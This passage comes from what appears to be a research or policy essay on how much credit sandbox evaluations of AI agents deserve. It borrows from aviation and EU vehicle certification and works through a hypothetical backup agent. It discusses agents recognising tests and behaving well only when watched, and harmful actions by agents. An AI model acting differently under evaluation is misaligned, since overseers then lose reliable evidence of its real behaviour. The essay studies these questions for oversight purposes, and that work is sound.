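| 7. Version control, and rules for carrying results to a new model | Software identification in the EU regulation; DO-330's limits on reuse | Expiry: Barrett and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues. Rules for carrying results over: inference |
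| 8. Independent assessment | Independent checks in DO-178C; approval authorities | Barrett and colleagues |
| 9. Monitoring that can withdraw credit | In-service monitoring and reporting in the EU regulation | Checking forecasts after release: Williams and colleagues. Withdrawing credit: inference |

### The claim and the domain

A usable claim about the backup agent might be that it will take a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 100 jobs, over 1,000 jobs at ten named companies with payments capped at $100. Unlike "the agent is safe," this claim is specific enough for an assessor to check and reject if the evidence contradicts it.

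The developer should also say what the result will be used for. The digital bank Nubank uses simulation only to screen customer-service agents before live tests, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes, and such batches have exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. Nubank uses mocks in place of any tools that could change a customer's records, so the simulation doesn't test delays, lasting changes or side effects. The bank uses results with real customers to decide whether to deploy an agent. Helicopter engineers would call this use of simulation de-risking, and it doesn't require much validation of the sandbox.

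A precise claim can be meaningless if the domain it covers is vague. Google DeepMind's argument covered "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether that meant one research group or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Gmail and Android. The same model could do far more damage if it were deployed across all of Google. For the backup agent, a description of the domain would list the kinds of company, the tools and permissions, the longest job, and who can interrupt it.

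### Instruments that can return no verdict

Zhan and colleagues used a camera to check whether the real lights were on. Before accepting its evidence, they tested whether it could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one in that day's light. If the camera failed this test or a recording was missing, they marked the run "abstain" and counted it as neither a pass nor a failure. A grader that followed this rule would have abstained on the backup agent when the payment log was missing. Evaluators also have to report the number of abstentions, because otherwise they could improve a score by discarding the runs that were hard to judge.

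Evaluators need to check an AI grader against something other than another AI grader. *GAUGE* (2026) proposes using a program that can establish whether the task succeeded. One of its measures is the share of conversations rated satisfactory by the grader in which the task actually failed. This works for tasks with a checkable outcome, such as a refund. For harm that no program can recognise, evaluators would still need human-labelled transcripts.

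### How close forecasts came to real use

Williams and colleagues extended OpenAI's earlier work on replaying ChatGPT conversations. Their study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using the same graders for the forecast and the check. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would misuse the browser as a calculator, a behavior OpenAI had already found in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error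 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well on average as the replays. The replays were better mainly at predicting rate changes of half or more, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. For behaviours with changes that large, they beat the simple forecast in 8 of 11 categories.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. Another model compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time when the imitation was basic. When the imitating model had the original code, past tool replies and read-only access to network services, the error rate rose to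 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing. This shows that a convincing sandbox for coding is possible when the developer has detailed records of the real work.

The comparison has to use tasks that weren't used to build or adjust the sandbox, just as engineers don't validate a braking model on the stops they used to adjust it. Realistic simulated users also matter. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which assistants did substantially worse when the user was played by models trained on real conversations than when ordinary AI assistants played the part.

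### Awareness, effort and expiry

A clean result needs evidence that the agent behaved as it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) asks evaluators to test or control for a model's awareness of being tested if it could affect the result, and to try several ways of prompting the model.

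Evaluators who claim that a model can't do something also have to show how hard they tried to get it to succeed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of hacking tests in which scores kept rising as the models received more text to work with, up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). A test that stops much earlier will usually understate what an attacker could achieve.

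Both kinds of evidence can expire when the system or the test conditions change. The EU driving regulation provides for an identification number for the software that affects a vehicle's approval. An agent would need a similar record of its model, standing instructions, tools, permissions and monitors. When Zhan and colleagues kept one agent program but replaced the model and the service that ran it, the share of runs that followed the planned scenario rose from 52–88 percent to 100 percent. They conclude that if any condition of the test changes, the result "must be re-earned".

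Taken literally, that would mean starting again after every small update. A more workable rule would treat the score and the validation of the sandbox separately. The score should apply only to the model tested, but evidence that the mock payment service behaves like a real one can be reused if the new model doesn't use the service in new ways or notice flaws that the old one missed.

### Outside assessors and withdrawal

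Barrett and colleagues found new problems using only published material and limited contact with Google DeepMind. An assessor judging requirement 4 would need much more access. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outside evaluators generally can't see evidence from real use, because users' conversations are private. The developer therefore controls the data that could contradict its sandbox results. A regulator or a trusted assessor with confidential access could check the comparison with real use without publishing the conversations.

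Once cars are on the road, the EU regulation distinguishes between monitoring, in which the manufacturer gathers evidence of how safely they drive, and reporting, in which it passes evidence on. A developer of AI agents could do both after release and state in advance which findings would cancel the credit given to its sandbox evaluation. Otherwise it will decide what counts as a serious discrepancy after seeing one, when the product already has customers.

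### A hypothetical agent with 3,000 clean runs

In a hypothetical example, a later version of the backup agent completes 3,000 different sandbox jobs and the grader flags no harmful action. The 3/n rule then gives 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful actions in the sandbox is below about 0.1 percent.

Next, suppose a comparison with real use shows that the real rate could be up to five times the sandbox rate. The limit then becomes 0.5 percent, or 5,000 harmful actions in a million jobs.

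The grader also misses some harmful actions. The evaluators give it 100 transcripts that each contain one, and it catches 90. With 95 percent confidence, its true detection rate is at least about 84 percent. Dividing the limit by 0.84 to account for missed actions raises it to about 0.6 percent.

Finally, suppose the agent recognised up to half the runs as tests and would have behaved well in those runs whatever its real tendencies. Then only 1,500 runs can be counted as informative, and the limit doubles.

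| What the calculation allows for | Limit on the real rate | Harmful actions per million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful action in 3,000 runs | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Real rate up to five times the sandbox rate | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Grader catches at least 84 percent | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| Agent recognises up to half the runs | 1.2% | 12,000 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate could be zero. The last row may also count the same problem twice. If the comparison with real use included the effect of awareness, the factor of five already covers it.

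The first row assumes that the 3,000 jobs are independent and resemble the jobs the agent will do. If the evaluators had run 30 tasks 100 times each, they would have learned a lot about those 30 tasks and much less about others. Even if the agent never misbehaved in those runs, the result would be consistent with it misbehaving on up to about 10 percent of all tasks.

The factor of five has the weakest support of any number in the table. It falls within the range that Williams and colleagues found, but they measured single replies in ordinary chats, and one of their forecasts was too low by a factor of 21. With a factor of 21, the limit in the third row would be about 2.5 percent, or 25,000 harmful actions in a million jobs. The evaluators must also assume that the frequency of rare harmful actions differs between sandbox and workplace by no more than that of the common behaviours they could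 compare.

No factor can correct for a hazard that the sandbox leaves out. If harm occurs only when two agents edit the same file, and the sandbox contains one agent, the sandbox rate is zero, and multiplying it by five doesn't change that. Zhan and colleagues saw a similar problem with their lights. All 240 trials passed in the simulator, which by the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 1.25 percent, but a camera recorded 42 failures, about one for every six trials. The lights eventually reached the right state, but the simulator missed failures that lasted less than a second. A second simulator agreed with the first on every case both had tested, so agreement between simulators would have been falsely reassuring.

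Each added limit lowers the confidence that evaluators can claim in the result. If the factor of five is itself a 95 percent limit, the third row combines three such limits, and confidence in the result is at least 85 percent. To restore it to 95 percent, the evaluators could allow each limit a 1.7 percent chance of error. The 3 in the rule would then become about 4.1, and the grader's guaranteed catch rate would fall to about 82 percent. Even if the factor stayed at five, the combined limit would rise to about 8,400 in a million.

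### How much credit the 3,000 runs earn

The answer depends on what the agent can damage. Suppose first that the worst it can do is make a payment of up to $100 that the company can reverse, and that the company would accept harmful actions in 1 percent of jobs. The limit of 0.6 percent is within that tolerance. In the helicopter engineers' terms, the margin is 1 percent because the evaluators observed no harmful actions, and the uncertainty is 0.6 percent. The confidence ratio is therefore about 1.7, which is above the highest value in the engineers' illustrative matrix.

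That would support partial credit. The developer might begin a supervised trial at ten companies instead of one, with the sandbox runs replacing some of the early jobs. It would not justify full credit, because the evaluators have never compared the rate of harmful actions in the sandbox with the rate in real use. Even partial credit depends on the evidence about whether the agent knew it was being tested. If the agent may have recognised half the runs as tests, the limit of 1.2 percent exceeds the tolerance and the ratio falls to about 0.8.

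Now suppose the agent can delete a customer's only copy of its data, and the company would accept this in no more than 1 job in 100,000. With the same factor of five and the same grader, the developer would need about 1.8 million clean runs, so its 3,000 runs would count at most as de-risking.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how much a clean result should change someone's mind. By Kaur's formula, 3,000 clean runs multiply the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 by about 4.5. The same runs raise the odds that the rate is 1 in 200,000 rather than 1 in 100,000 by only 1.5 percent. A clean test can therefore be strong evidence about fairly common harms and almost no evidence about rare ones.

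If every sandbox job had contained an exposed password, the evaluators could multiply the 0.6 percent by the earlier limit of 2 such passwords per 1,000 real jobs to get 12 misuses per million jobs. But that figure would cover only misuse of exposed passwords, and it would depend on a fourth limit, on how often those passwords occur.

A developer can use the same numbers to decide when to withdraw credit. At a rate of 0.6 percent, a trial of 1,000 jobs would produce six harmful actions on average, and eleven or more only about 4 percent of the time. A developer that waited for the eleventh before concluding that the sandbox was wrong would have kept the credit in place through the first ten. It would do better to suspend the credit after the first harmful action that could not have happened in the sandbox, because that action reveals a hazard the 3,000 runs never tested.

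### Whether AI developers are borrowing the right things

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want AI developers to borrow more from safety engineering. They object that AI researchers have adopted the name and general idea of a safety case but mostly use them to justify release after the model is finished. In aviation, an engine is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and the tests confirm those decisions. An AI developer that trains a model first and then looks for reasons to release it has skipped most of that process. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", in which developers use a safety case merely to approve what they had already decided to do.

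Safety cases also have critics within AI research. Greenblatt thinks that they encourage poor reasoning, which he calls bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers can stop testing once they have made a single convincing case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to gather evidence of risk throughout a system's life, including after release.

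A developer that sets out to prove its model safe will tend to find supporting evidence, whatever the format of the argument. Barrett and colleagues tried to counter this by writing three opposing cases, each arguing that the evidence did not justify deployment. An assessor could require a developer to answer such a case before giving its sandbox evaluation any credit.

### Extrapolating without physics

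A helicopter simulator can predict flight at 9,000 feet from tests at 7,000 because the same laws of motion apply at both heights. No known law lets evaluators use an agent's behaviour with an exposed password to predict what it would do with the key that authorises software updates. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough for very high confidence. Engineers must also thoroughly understand the internal workings of critical components, and nobody understands a large language model that well.

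This objection is largely right, and it should limit the credit given to sandbox results. Evaluators can still predict behaviour in situations much like those they have compared with real use, and sometimes in slightly less similar ones. Zhan and colleagues used measured trials to predict failures in a setup they had not yet measured, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. Their predictions beat a simpler forecast in all eleven sessions. But that experiment concerned the timing of household devices, which is much more regular than an agent's choices.

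Developers can also rely less on the model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue for focusing on the safe use of AI rather than on "safe AI". If the payment service refuses any transfer above $100, the claim that the agent can't transfer more depends on an ordinary program, which engineers can understand and test by methods like DO-178C's. Singh and colleagues add that such a guard needs its own evidence and offers little protection if it relies on the same faulty information as the agent.

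### Disasters that nobody can stage

Live tests can make up for some of a sandbox's lack of realism. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) describes controlled and live evaluations as complementary. But catastrophes can't be tested live, because nobody can let an agent attack a real power grid to check a sandbox result. Replaying ordinary use won't help much either, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million.

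Aviation offers a partial answer for events that are too dangerous to test directly. Leonardo earned credit for a helicopter procedure that avoided a real touchdown with the engines off, although it had measurements from less dangerous flights. Evaluators of AI agents can similarly look for the ordinary steps that would lead to a disaster. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which Barrett and colleagues cite, one faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Evaluators can safely test whether an agent would send out an unreviewed update and whether the company's controls would stop it.

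*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) proposes testing agents in stages that come closer to real conditions. Evaluators would first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator, then use test copies of real applications, and finally allow limited real work in which a person approves any consequential action. Evaluators can use each stage to validate the one before it, but only for actions people are willing to allow.

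Better attacks can also provide more evidence than extra runs. Kaur imagines testers who could provoke harm from an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and from a safe one 10 percent of the time. If they tried once and failed, the odds that the model was safe would rise ninefold. With ordinary prompts that provoked harm once in 1,000 tries from the unsafe model and half as often from the safe one, it would take about 4,400 runs without harm to shift the odds as much. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring a real team's rates would require models known to have the catastrophic tendency.

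For the rarest harms, developers can't rely on tests alone. Kaur calculates that if the original harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent prompts without a harmful result can't double the odds that the rate has been halved. A developer that can't show that a disaster is sufficiently unlikely can still deny the agent the access it would need to cause one.

### Models that change every few months

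The external review of Google DeepMind's argument took six people about one day a week for three months. A developer might replace its model before such a review ends. Aircraft software changes too, but manufacturers don't usually replace the whole flight computer every few months.

A validated harness and a set of labelled transcripts can be reused for several models, so much of the work needn't be repeated each time. At Nubank's pace, 3,000 short automated conversations would take about five hours, though long agent jobs would take much longer. Human judgement is the slow part, so reviewers could examine the argument and the sandbox once, then concentrate on what has changed.

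Rapid model changes don't justify lowering the standard either. If a model changes before anyone can assess it, the developer can limit its permissions until there is enough evidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers' safety arguments rely on models lacking certain abilities, some of which the developers are deliberately improving. Developers should therefore state in the argument what behaviour would make it invalid.

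Evidence from a sandbox evaluation can go out of date even when the model stays the same, so an expiry date would help. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Changes to the system's instructions and to users' requests may explain part of this.

### Agents without a fixed domain

Users might ask the same general-purpose agent to repair a database and negotiate a contract. No list of test tasks can represent everything they might ask for.

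Cars that are allowed to go anywhere have the same problem, and the EU began by approving narrower uses. Its 2022 regulation covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, or in a parking facility. The manufacturer must also provide for situations the car can't handle, for instance by having it stop in a safe place.

A company can set similar boundaries through an agent's accounts and permissions. The backup agent might have access to one database server, work for no more than four hours, and hand the job to a person if the repair requires anything else. Software should enforce these limits, because the agent might not follow instructions in its prompt. The sandbox then has to represent only what the agent can reach. The limits make the agent less useful, and tests in such a sandbox can't justify giving an agent unrestricted access to the company's systems.

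### Who could afford the rules

Large AI companies can pay for evaluators and already have the records of real use that the fourth requirement calls for. A start-up may have neither the money nor the records. If every agent needed the full set of evidence, the rules could shield the companies whose products pose the greatest risks from new competitors.

The effort put into a sandbox evaluation should therefore depend on the possible harm, as it does under DO-178C and NASA's standard. A start-up whose agent drafts replies for a person to approve would need little more than Nubank's kind of screening. A company whose agent can move large sums or change critical software should expect to pay for an independent review. The four person-months that Barrett and colleagues needed are little work compared with developing a frontier model.

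Public data can make up for some of the missing records. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, these forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. A small company could use such a collection and accept a larger margin. But WildChat contains chats, and Williams and colleagues caution that public data on agents at work would need separate validation. Until someone collects and validates such data, the fourth requirement will favour companies that already have many customers.
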